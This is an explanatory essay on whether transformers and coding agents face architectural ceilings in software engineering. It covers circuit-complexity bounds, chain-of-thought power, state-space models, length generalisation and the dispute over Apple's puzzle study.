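# Can deep neural networks reach general software-engineering ability? The case for and against architectural ceilings

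## What would a ceiling on AI software engineering be?

Software engineering is the work of building programs that other people rely on and keeping them running as needs change. Language models, which are neural networks that predict text, have become an everyday tool for this work. Brodsky reports in *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* that 82% of developers said they used AI coding tools at least weekly in 2025. Researchers disagree about how capable these models can become. Some think they have an architectural ceiling, a limit on ability that comes from the network's design and that more training, data or tools would not remove. Others think the models' shortcomings are all problems that engineering will gradually solve.

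A plateau is a lasting slowdown in measured progress, whatever its cause. A ceiling would eventually produce a plateau, but so would a shortage of computer chips, and a graph of progress would look the same in both cases.

### How a transformer produces text

Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for its number in the model's vocabulary. The network turns each token number into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a second operation then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens,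 adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token.

The designers fix the number of layers before training, so a closing bracket and the answer to a hard question get the same number of stages of computation. A model can get around this, at least partly, by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each step becomes input for later passes, so a longer chain means more computation in sequence. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, uses the term "reasoning model" for a language model trained or prompted to use extra computation this way.

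The network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use the model, so it keeps no record of earlier sessions unless other software supplies one. That record must fit in the model's context window. The window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at one time, including its own output, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

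The network first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text and code. Developers then often add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. A verifier is anything that checks work automatically, such as a compiler, a test suite or a proof checker.

### From language model to coding agent

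On its own, a language model only outputs text. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. It does this through a harness, the ordinary software around the model that provides tools, memory, retries and checks.

Bolin describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a failing test. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a command to run the tests, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message for the user instead.

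Because the history goes back to the model at every step, the prompt keeps growing, and hundreds of tool calls can fill the context window. Once the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a process called compaction. A harness also limits what the model can do. Raschka lists checks that run before any command: whether the tool exists, whether its arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve, and whether the file is inside the project. He speculates that one of the best open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) would perform about as well as the leading commercial ones in a similar harness.

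If he is even roughly right, it matters a lot whether a claimed ceiling applies to the model or to the agent. An agent can multiply two long numbers by writing and running a one-line script, even if its model cannot do so in one forward pass. A limit on the network limits software engineering only if the agent cannot overcome it by writing out steps, using tools or checking its work.

### The whole job

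General software-engineering ability means being able to do an engineer's entire job: finding out what people want, designing a system, coding it, debugging it, reviewing other people's changes, maintaining the system for years and taking responsibility when it fails. MIT computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama complains in the university's *Can AI really code?* (2025) that popular accounts reduce this to "the undergrad programming part", in which a programmer is given the specification of a small function and implements it.

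*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a long survey, sorts the work by three measures: its scope, from a single function up to a whole project; its logical complexity; and how much a human steps in. A task can rank high on one measure and low on another. Refactoring, which means reworking code without changing what it does, is often logically simple but can spread across an entire codebase, while a short program for a graphics chip may need very complex logic and touch only one file. According to the survey, an AI software engineer would have to be capable across all three measures.

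Some of their examples concern work that no specification spells out. In astropy, a Python library for astronomers, an issue requested support for loading data from a new file format. The request did not mention saving, but developers who add a format usually write the code to save to it as well. The models that attempted the issue wrote only the loading code. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, makes the broader point that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that goals may change as people work.

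Design is similarly open-ended. Gu and colleagues imagine an engineer designing a restaurant's database, who must decide whether to store customer reviews in a separate table and which indexes to build, since an index speeds up some searches but takes memory and needs constant updating. The right choice depends on how the owner will use the system. Software also needs years of upkeep. One migration from version 2.13 of the Scala language to version 3 took about a year. Companies still run more than 220 billion lines of COBOL, a language from 1959, and many put off replacing it because the job is enormous and mistakes in old business logic can be dangerous. By contrast, Gu and colleagues think the review of proposed changes is relatively easy to automate.

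Their list does not include accountability for the system. Accountability is partly a legal and social matter, since a company decides whom it will hold responsible. But it also sets a standard of reliability, because few firms would give sole charge of a payment system to an engineer if someone else had to check every change.

The survey dates from March 2025, so its model results are out of date, but its description of software engineering work has held up better. It describes nine challenges, including long-term planning, large codebases and unfamiliar languages, and proposes research that might ease them. It does not argue for a ceiling. Its stated goal is for machines to do most routine development while humans decide what to build and how to settle the difficult tradeoffs, so even fully achieving it would leave part of the job to humans.

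### Four different claims

Someone who says AI coding will hit a ceiling may mean that the network cannot compute something software engineering requires, that training will not find a solution the network could represent, that the work costs too much, or that progress has slowed for some other reason. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support another.

The first claim is about computation. Suppose a program keeps five values in five variables and swaps pairs of them ten thousand times, and a transformer must say in its very next token which variable ends up with the first value. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the list of swaps is. Whether those layers suffice for lists of every length is a mathematical question, so the evidence that counts is a proof with its assumptions stated. Those assumptions should include whether the model can write intermediate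 steps and whether it can use tools, because a coding agent would simply run the program. Failed tests cannot prove a limit, because the same network might succeed with different weights. The limit must also be one that people don't share. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, but engineers have no general method for that either, so the result gives no reason to expect machines to stall below them.

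A network might be able to represent a solution that training never finds. Gu and colleagues cite Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct, which solved 83% of a set of short programming problems in Python but only 27% in D, a much rarer language. The same network produced both scores, so its design can hardly explain the gap. The likely cause is the scarcity of D code in the training data. If training on more D closes the gap, the lower score did not reflect an architectural ceiling.

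Good design is a harder case because models may lack a verifier to train against. A test suite can check whether code gives the right output, but not whether another team will find it easy to extend in four years. Gu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning against tests gives high reward to code that is correct but poor, and they cite work in which models repeated existing code instead of reusing the project's abstractions. Training on one skill also doesn't automatically improve related ones. In one experiment they describe, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on pairs of descriptions and code made models better at writing programs but no better at understanding them or reasoning about what they do when run. In another, practice at predicting programs' inputs and outputs did improve reasoning. Informative tests of this kind of claim would therefore change the data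 or the reward and measure what carries over to work unlike the training tasks. If many well-designed attempts all failed, that would be strong evidence of a ceiling, but not proof.

Cost is a more mundane obstacle, but it can be just as limiting. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave the same one-sentence request for a retro video-game maker to a single agent and to a harness with three agents: one planned, one wrote the code, and one clicked through the running application looking for bugs. The single agent's product looked plausible, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the person who judged it had also built the harness. The later result is more relevant to the question of ceilings, because a newer model needed less of the harness. When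 Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the step that split the work into short stages, and found that the bug-hunting agent was no longer worth its cost on tasks the model could comfortably handle.

So a price that looks prohibitive can fall within one model generation, though total spending may still rise. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026) reports that OpenAI's average researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October 2026, at the company's list prices. The relevant measure for a cost ceiling is how the full cost of an accepted change, including failed attempts and human checking, compares with an engineer's pay over time. If that cost rose much faster than the size of the project, cheaper computing might never offset the increase, and cost would act as a ceiling in practice.

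Progress can also slow for reasons largely unrelated to what a network can do. Reinforcement learning on real software needs thousands of projects that a machine can install and run. In early 2025, Gu and colleagues found that the available collections held only a few thousand tasks from at most a thousand repositories, all in Python. Installing an arbitrary project is fiddly, and storing a few hundred of them can take hundreds of gigabytes. A developer who ran out of such projects might see progress flatten. If progress resumed once somebody built more, that would suggest the shortage had caused the slowdown.

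METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for brakes of this sort at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major brake over the next twelve months. But METR said it was not confident of this, and Anthropic had removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's records to argue that success on real work lags far behind what benchmark trends suggest. Both could be right, since the index behind METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to check. Whether progress has slowed may therefore depend on the measure used.

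### Who says what

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of deep learning, calls reliability the key problem in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He credits much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and harnesses more than to bigger models. OpenAI is more optimistic and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because an agent with a good harness could succeed even if Marcus is right about the limits of the model on its own.

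OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's own agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research and development tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae, citing the same report, notes that part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Some OpenAI researchers still described the agents' output as low-quality work that needs close review.

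## What can a transformer provably not compute?

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) contains the best-known proof about what transformers can compute. It shows that a transformer that must answer in one forward pass, without writing any steps first, can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Complexity theorists strongly suspect that TC0 leaves out some simple tasks, including keeping track of five variables while a program swaps their values. The limit disappears once the model can write out its steps or run code.

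### Circuits of fixed depth

In this branch of mathematics, a circuit is a set of connected simple gates, each of which takes in some bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can run at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes when there is enough hardware.

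TC0 contains the problems that circuits with majority gates can solve at a fixed depth, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. A transformer has the same structure, because a longer input gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how the proofs build a small circuit for each operation inside a layer, then join the circuits layer by layer, so that a fixed number of layers gives a fixed overall depth. The circuit for attention needs majority gates because attention averages over many tokens, and averaging requires counting.

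The proof depends on how precisely the network stores its numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal allow a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to point to any position in the input. Real hardware is more limited, using 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a fixed number of bits confines the transformer to AC0, the smaller class that remains without majority gates. Earlier theorists had shown that transformers with unlimited precision could compute anything a computer can, but no chip has unlimited precision.

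TC0 is larger than it may sound, since it includes adding up or multiplying together a long list of whole numbers. To show that a transformer cannot solve a problem in one pass, theorists need to show that the problem is outside TC0. Nobody has proved this for any problem solvable in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length), so every such impossibility result rests on a conjecture. For solving systems of linear equations, the conjecture is that TC0 is smaller than the class of all polynomial-time problems. Tracking swapped variables requires the stronger conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe both conjectures.

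### Five variables, ten thousand swaps

Here is the swapping problem in Python, cut down to three swaps.

```python
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b = b, a
b, e = e, b
a, c = c, a
```

The value 1 moves from `a` to `b` and then to `e`, and the variables end up holding 3, 5, 2, 4 and 1. The hard version has ten thousand such lines, and the transformer must answer immediately. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains the limit with almost the same example.

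Some tracking problems can be solved without following the steps in order. If a program flips a light switch thousands of times, it is enough to check whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a circuit with majority gates can do at fixed depth. This shortcut doesn't work for swaps, because swapping `a` with `b` and then `b` with `e` gives a different result from doing the same swaps in the opposite order. But order also matters with only four variables, and that version is still in TC0, so order dependence alone does not make the problem hard.

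Five is the smallest number of variables at which the known shortcuts fail, because of a theorem that David Barrington published in 1989. Let p and q be two ways of rearranging the variables. Suppose a program applies p if bit x is 1, applies q if bit y is 1, then undoes p if it applied p and undoes q if it applied q. If either bit is 0, everything cancels. If both are 1, and p and q give different results in different orders, the variables end up rearranged, so the program has computed x AND y. With five variables, p and q can be chosen so that the resulting rearrangement can serve as the p or q of a larger AND, to any depth of nesting. With four or fewer, repeated nesting eventually leaves the variables in their original order whatever the bits are. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that any rearrangement breaks down into swaps of two variables, so a list of swaps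 can imitate any circuit in NC1. If a fixed-depth circuit could follow all such lists, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

Writing down the state makes the problem easy. After each swap, the model writes the current five values:

```
2 1 3 4 5
2 5 3 4 1
3 5 2 4 1
```

Each line of the notes depends only on the previous line and one swap. Attention can fetch both, and a fixed number of layers is enough to apply the swap. The drawback is length, since ten thousand swaps require at least 50,000 tokens of notes, assuming each value takes one token.

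*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested a transformer trained to write out each command a program executes, followed by the values of all its variables. On programs that repeatedly rearranged five variables, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 operations. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, also got worse as the programs grew. The specialised model usually went wrong by writing a command that was not in the program. When given the correct command at every step, it got the final values right for 90% of the programs with 128 operations. So the model could perform the updates that should be easy in theory, and most of its trouble came from copying out the program, which is a problem of reliability in long chains that depth bounds do not address.

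### How much does a chain of thought add?

Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their proof does not cover a model that reads back its own output. Later work studies how much computational power this adds, depending on how fast the number of written steps grows with the input length, n. The table simplifies the main results collected by Kolaitis and Sengupta. Some of these results assume an idealised form of attention that splits its weight evenly among the best-matching tokens.

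| Steps written for an input of n tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All linear-time problems, and none that need much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the polynomial-time problems |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The stronger results come from making a transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol under the head, attention adds up the past moves to get the current position, looks for the last time the head was there, and retrieves what the machine wrote then. The text serves as the machine's memory. In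 the unlimited case this makes the transformer Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation. These results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that transformers can solve more problems as their chains of thought get longer. For any reasonable step budget r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, some problems can be solved with about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with about r(n). Unlike the result on swapped variables, this one doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture.

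Their proof uses the fact that Turing machines and transformers can simulate each other. A transformer needs about t written steps to simulate t steps of a machine, and a machine needs at most about t³ steps to simulate t written steps. Mathematicians have known since 1965 that a machine can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³, so a transformer can solve more problems with t⁹ written steps than with t. To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues suppose that raising the number of written steps from r to r^(1+ε) gains nothing. By padding inputs with dummy symbols, they show that raising it to r^(1+2ε) would then gain nothing either, and then r^(1+4ε), and so on until the exponent reaches nine, which contradicts the earlier result.

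A transformer with a fixed amount of computation is therefore limited, but so is every computer with a fixed running time. A more practical question is how many steps a given task needs. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, a chain whose length grows only with log n is too short to follow the swaps. A more general bound comes from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine, which can reproduce r written steps in roughly r² + n² time. A problem that takes a Turing machine n⁶ steps therefore needs a chain of roughly n³ steps or more, or about a billion at n = 1,000. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite 2025 work by Bavandpour and colleagues that derives minimum chain lengths for a range of natural algorithmic problems, again for an idealised form of attention. Le and colleagues leave open whether their hierarchy extends to chains with fewer than n steps.

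### Running the program instead

A chain of thought that simulates a program grows with the program's running time, so simulating a two-line loop that runs a billion times would take billions of tokens. A coding agent can avoid this by giving the program to an interpreter. The ten thousand swaps are already valid Python, so the agent needs only a short command to run the file and a few tokens to read the result. If the swaps come as English instructions, the model has to translate each one into a line of code, but it doesn't have to track where anything ends up.

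The interpreter is an ordinary computer, so the network's depth no longer limits how long the calculation can be. The model still has to write the right program and understand the output. Much of a software engineer's work is like this, and the TC0 result has little bearing on it. Even writing a function of a few dozen lines takes hundreds of forward passes, each of which can read the output of earlier ones, so ordinary code generation falls outside the conditions of the original theorem.

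Running code does not answer every question about it. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) describes cases where reading a program does not reveal what it will do next. Its path may depend on a random number or a reply from an outside service. An agent can often find out by running the program, if it has access to the service. Working backwards, for example from an error message to the input that caused it, is harder because many inputs may fit and the agent has to search. A test run also covers only one input, and engineers often want a guarantee for all of them. Tools such as type checkers and proof checkers can provide some of these guarantees.

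### Do other designs escape the bound?

Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba, two prominent state-space models, also stay within TC0. State-space models had seemed a natural way around the limit because they read text in order and carry forward a state, a block of numbers that each new token updates. Both S4 and Mamba update the state by multiplying it by a matrix, a grid of numbers. S4 uses the same matrix every time, while Mamba's matrices only scale each number in the state separately. Scalings give the same result in any order, so they cannot represent swaps, whose order matters.

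A small change fixes this, which is to let each token determine a full matrix. One of the available matrices can then be a swap, and Merrill and colleagues proved that a single layer of this type can follow any sequence of swaps. In their experiments, one layer also learned to track rearrangements of five objects over long sequences, as did one layer of an older recurrent network. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. But they also needed more layers on an easier task that is in TC0, so a failure in this experiment could mean that training failed to find a solution the network could represent.

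DeltaNet, another design that carries a state forward, may need only a small change to track variables. Its updates multiply the state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length one and β is a number. The model computes k and β from the current token. With β between 0 and 1, the update shrinks the state along k. Letting β reach 2 allows the update to reverse the state along k, which swaps two entries when k points along the difference between them. Siems and colleagues trained this version on records of Python sessions, and it learned to track five variables where a transformer of the same size failed.

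Real programs can branch on information missing from the model's input. The model then has to track several possible states, with a probability for each, and rescale the probabilities whenever new output rules some states out. DeltaNet's simple updates cannot do this rescaling, and Siems and colleagues construct sequences on which its stored values shrink exponentially. They also report that designs with better state tracking have so far brought only modest gains on real-world tasks. If the single-pass limit were the main obstacle for coding models, removing it should probably have helped more, although these rival models are small and the comparison is far from complete.

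Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that the limit reflects a general "parallelism tradeoff". A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes training at huge scale practical, but they speculated that any equally parallel design would have similar limits. Older recurrent networks avoid the limit partly because they compute each state from the one before it. The tradeoff may be mild, though. One can follow ten thousand swaps in 14 rounds, rather than ten thousand sequential stages, by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on.

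Looped transformers exploit this by feeding their layers' output back through the same layers several times before answering. Latent thought is a related approach in which the model passes its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) showed that looping a number of times proportional to log n is enough to solve every problem in TC1, a larger class whose circuits have depth proportional to log n. With the same number of written steps, a transformer remains limited to TC0. A loop can update many parts of a calculation at once, while a chain of thought records one result at a time. The proof allows the network to grow wider with the input and to differ for each input length, so it compares idealised designs. *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (2025) applies a similar idea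 to state-space models, which can handle the five-object problem when they repeat their own updates.

Written steps also have an advantage, because a model picks its tokens partly at random. Xu and Sato found counting problems that a chain of thought can solve approximately by sampling and that latent thought without randomness is unlikely to solve exactly. But a chain of unlimited length can already compute anything a computer can, so these designs mostly offer speed and don't extend the list of solvable problems.

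### Does the theorem imply a ceiling?

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the depth bound, among other arguments, to explain why transformers struggle with exact reasoning. It acknowledges that written steps remove the bound. It also wrongly lists multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer cannot compute. A fixed-depth circuit can work out all the carries at once, so addition is even in AC0. As evidence of the difficulty, the paper cites a best score of 29.2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. That low score was poor evidence of a built-in limit, because by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

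The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal say that it does not rule out a transformer solving hard problems on short inputs, and inputs short enough for this can still be very long in practice. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes 20 rounds. If each round needed three layers, the total would be 60, so a 64-layer transformer could in principle follow all the swaps in one forward pass. Writing those swaps out would take several million tokens.

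The mismatch is far more extreme for a bound that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with L layers cannot chain together L lookups once the input is long enough. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that, for a 28-layer model, the proof guarantees failure only for inputs of at least about 10^(10^34) tokens, a number with too many digits to write down.

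Models may still run out of depth at much shorter lengths than the proofs require. Kurtulush tested three small models on several benchmarks, with and without room to write out their reasoning. Written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by at most 4.6 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, as one would expect if the mathematics needed more sequential work than the layers could supply. Results on short Python tasks were mixed, with two models gaining 23 and 9 points and the third losing 29. Kurtulush's labels for how much sequential work each benchmark needs were rough, and a second model asked to classify the problems often disagreed with them. Even so, the results suggest that the lack of depth matters at ordinary lengths and that writing out steps largely makes up for it on mathematics.

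The theorem only shows that a transformer can't solve every case, which leaves open whether it could solve typical ones. For the swaps, typical cases are about as hard as the hardest. If you insert a random rearrangement and then its inverse into every gap in a sequence, and merge them with their neighbours, the new sequence looks random but has the same result. A method that worked on nearly all random sequences could therefore solve any sequence. Ordinary code is much easier. Programs rarely shuffle the same few variables thousands of times, and you can often find a variable's value by finding the last line that set it. Transformers are good at that kind of lookup.

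None of these results identifies an engineering task that people can do but a coding agent with notes and tools cannot. In the standard example, someone following ten thousand swaps in their head would almost certainly lose track, and nobody could give the answer at a glance, which is the fairer comparison with a single forward pass. With more time and a sheet of paper, a careful person could do it by writing out each state, as a model can.

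## Do models learn procedures that carry over to longer and unfamiliar problems?

A transformer with the right weights can carry out any computation if it writes out enough steps, but training has to find those weights from examples of limited length. Length generalisation means solving longer instances of a problem than the training examples. Someone who learns column addition on three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit numbers, because the procedure stays the same. Language models often fail when problems grow like this. Newer models can handle longer problems than older ones before failing, and some of the best-known evidence came from flawed tests, but the weakness remains.

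### Why longer chains of thought go wrong

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) proves that a chain of thought adds much less power if the learned method must keep working at greater lengths. Under two common conditions, everything a transformer can reliably learn in this way lies in TC0, the class that already limits a single forward pass. The conditions are a finite alphabet (a fixed set of distinct tokens) and standard position encodings, which tell the network where each token stands in the text.

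The proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs mostly count tokens and compare the counts. Earlier work found that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a C-RASP program can do, and tend to fail on others. Kraus and colleagues show that if a C-RASP program can write the chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, the problem is in TC0. To extend this result to learning, they assume an idealised learner that fits every example up to some length and is biased towards simple networks. On a problem outside TC0, this learner will keep failing at some longer test lengths, however long its training examples become. The proof doesn't establish how much longer those tests must be, so it sets no limit at any particular length.

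Most of the difficulty with longer problems comes from two operations. One is copying a long string with repeated parts, because several places look alike and the model can continue from the wrong one. The other is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. The Turing-machine imitation in the earlier proofs depends on this lookup. A transformer can do the lookup at familiar lengths, but the theory predicts that the learned version will fail on longer texts.

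Kraus and colleagues get around both problems by changing what the model writes. They give every memory cell its own label, which they call a signpost token, so that no two places look alike. They also have the model record each change with the old value as well as the new one:

```
b: 0 -> 1
b: 1 -> 0
b: 0 -> 1
```

The log contains two changes to 1 and only one change away from it, so `b` must now be 1. The model can work this out by counting, without finding the last entry. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with both devices, their idealised learner can simulate any Turing machine at any length, using a chain whose length is roughly proportional to the machine's running time. Larger problems need more signposts, so the alphabet has to grow. A real model's vocabulary is fixed, but so is its context window, and it would need at most half as many signposts as the window has tokens.

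They trained small transformers with 25 million weights on problems up to length 30 and tested them on problems up to length 60. One task was to say whether a string contains an even number of ones. An ordinary chain of thought failed on longer strings, although this problem is inside TC0, while recording changes worked up to length 60. When the task was tracking five rearranged objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. These results come from the best three training runs for each format, chosen partly by their scores on longer problems, so a typical run may do worse.

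The formats also helped three existing open-weight models that had no special training. In one test, the models had to read a series of assignments and immediately give the variables' final values. They did much better when comments in the code listed each old and new value. So at least part of the difficulty comes from notation, which developers can change without changing the network. But Kraus and colleagues leave open how ordinary training could reliably find such solutions, and they admit that a good record of changes is hard to define for messier problems.

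How well a model solves problems larger than those it trained on also depends on the range of its training examples and on whether it can search. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, trained a very small transformer on Snowflake Sudoku, a variant that comes in different sizes. The network rules out candidates for each cell, guesses when it gets stuck, and starts again when it detects a contradiction. After training on sizes 6 to 8, it solved 99.4% of puzzles of sizes 9 and 10, but only 78.9% when it had to fill in every cell at once. After training on sizes 4 to 6, it solved 99.3% at size 7 but only 50% at size 10, where it gave wrong answers to another 31%.

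### Apple's puzzles

Experiments on full-size language models had already suggested that they learn familiar fragments of a procedure more readily than the whole procedure. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) summarises two of them. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) found that transformers solved multi-step problems mainly when parts of the required calculation had appeared often in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) found that models' scores varied noticeably when only the numbers in mathematics problems were changed. Adding an irrelevant clause cut performance by up to 65%.

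Zhang thinks the cause is architectural. In his example, Claude Sonnet 4 output that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, even though it could generate a correct explanation of how to compare decimals. But a fixed-depth circuit can easily compare two short numbers, so lack of depth can't explain this error. Poor training is at least as likely a cause as architecture. Zhang also limits his argument to models without tools or a reasoning scaffold.

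In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the most widely debated study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They used puzzles because they could make them larger without changing the rules and check every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

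The researchers tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, so finding a method was not the main obstacle.

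The models' performance also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing it made a mistake after about four, and it failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models saw few of them in training. If so, a puzzle's familiarity may affect performance more than its difficulty.

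### How much of the collapse was real?

Lawsen (2025) replied to Apple's paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. He pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat had no solution, yet Apple's simulator marked the models wrong on them. He also argued that long Tower of Hanoi answers run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for at most 12 or 13 disks.

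The point about impossible puzzles is plainly right, and Apple's revised paper drops those puzzles. But the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. The output limit is a weaker explanation, because the models began to fail at about eight disks, where the 255 moves need only some 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this but suggests that models cut long answers short anyway. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, and that an illegal move partway through is a mistake rather than a way of shortening the answer.

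Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and restarted from the resulting position, so no single answer was long. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

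On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, Gemini succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, so the 197 crossings repeat one simple routine. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are far fewer ways to succeed. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) proposes combining the number of steps with how local each move's effects are and how many moves are possible at each point.

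In his experiment most relevant to software engineering, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of asking them to list its 32,767 moves. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solutions to these puzzles were probably in the training data, so allowing programs would reveal little about reasoning. That is fair, and it also makes the Tower of Hanoi a poor test of whether a model can program something new. But the models could write a correct general procedure even though they failed to carry it out step by step, and software engineers mostly need to write procedures, not execute them.

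Apple's study still supports the narrower claim that reasoning models in 2025 often could not carry out a long procedure reliably, even when the procedure was known and even when it was done in small pieces. The study doesn't show that the network's design caused these failures, because it compared a few finished models and never varied how they were trained.

### Do newer models still fail?

Models newer than those in Apple's study also fail when puzzles become hard enough. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a suite of logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty. On ten of the puzzles, each with five examples per level, it solved all 50 trivial examples, 38 easy ones, 33 normal ones and 4 hard ones. On six of the ten, it also wrote less on average at the hard level than at the normal one, much like the models in Apple's study.

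Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found similar drops across nine puzzles in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They argue that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests that it relies on shallow rules of thumb. Their own formula for compounding errors undermines this argument. A model that gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles but only 8% of eight-disk ones. A small, steady error rate therefore also produces a sharp drop, because the number of moves grows so fast with each added disk.

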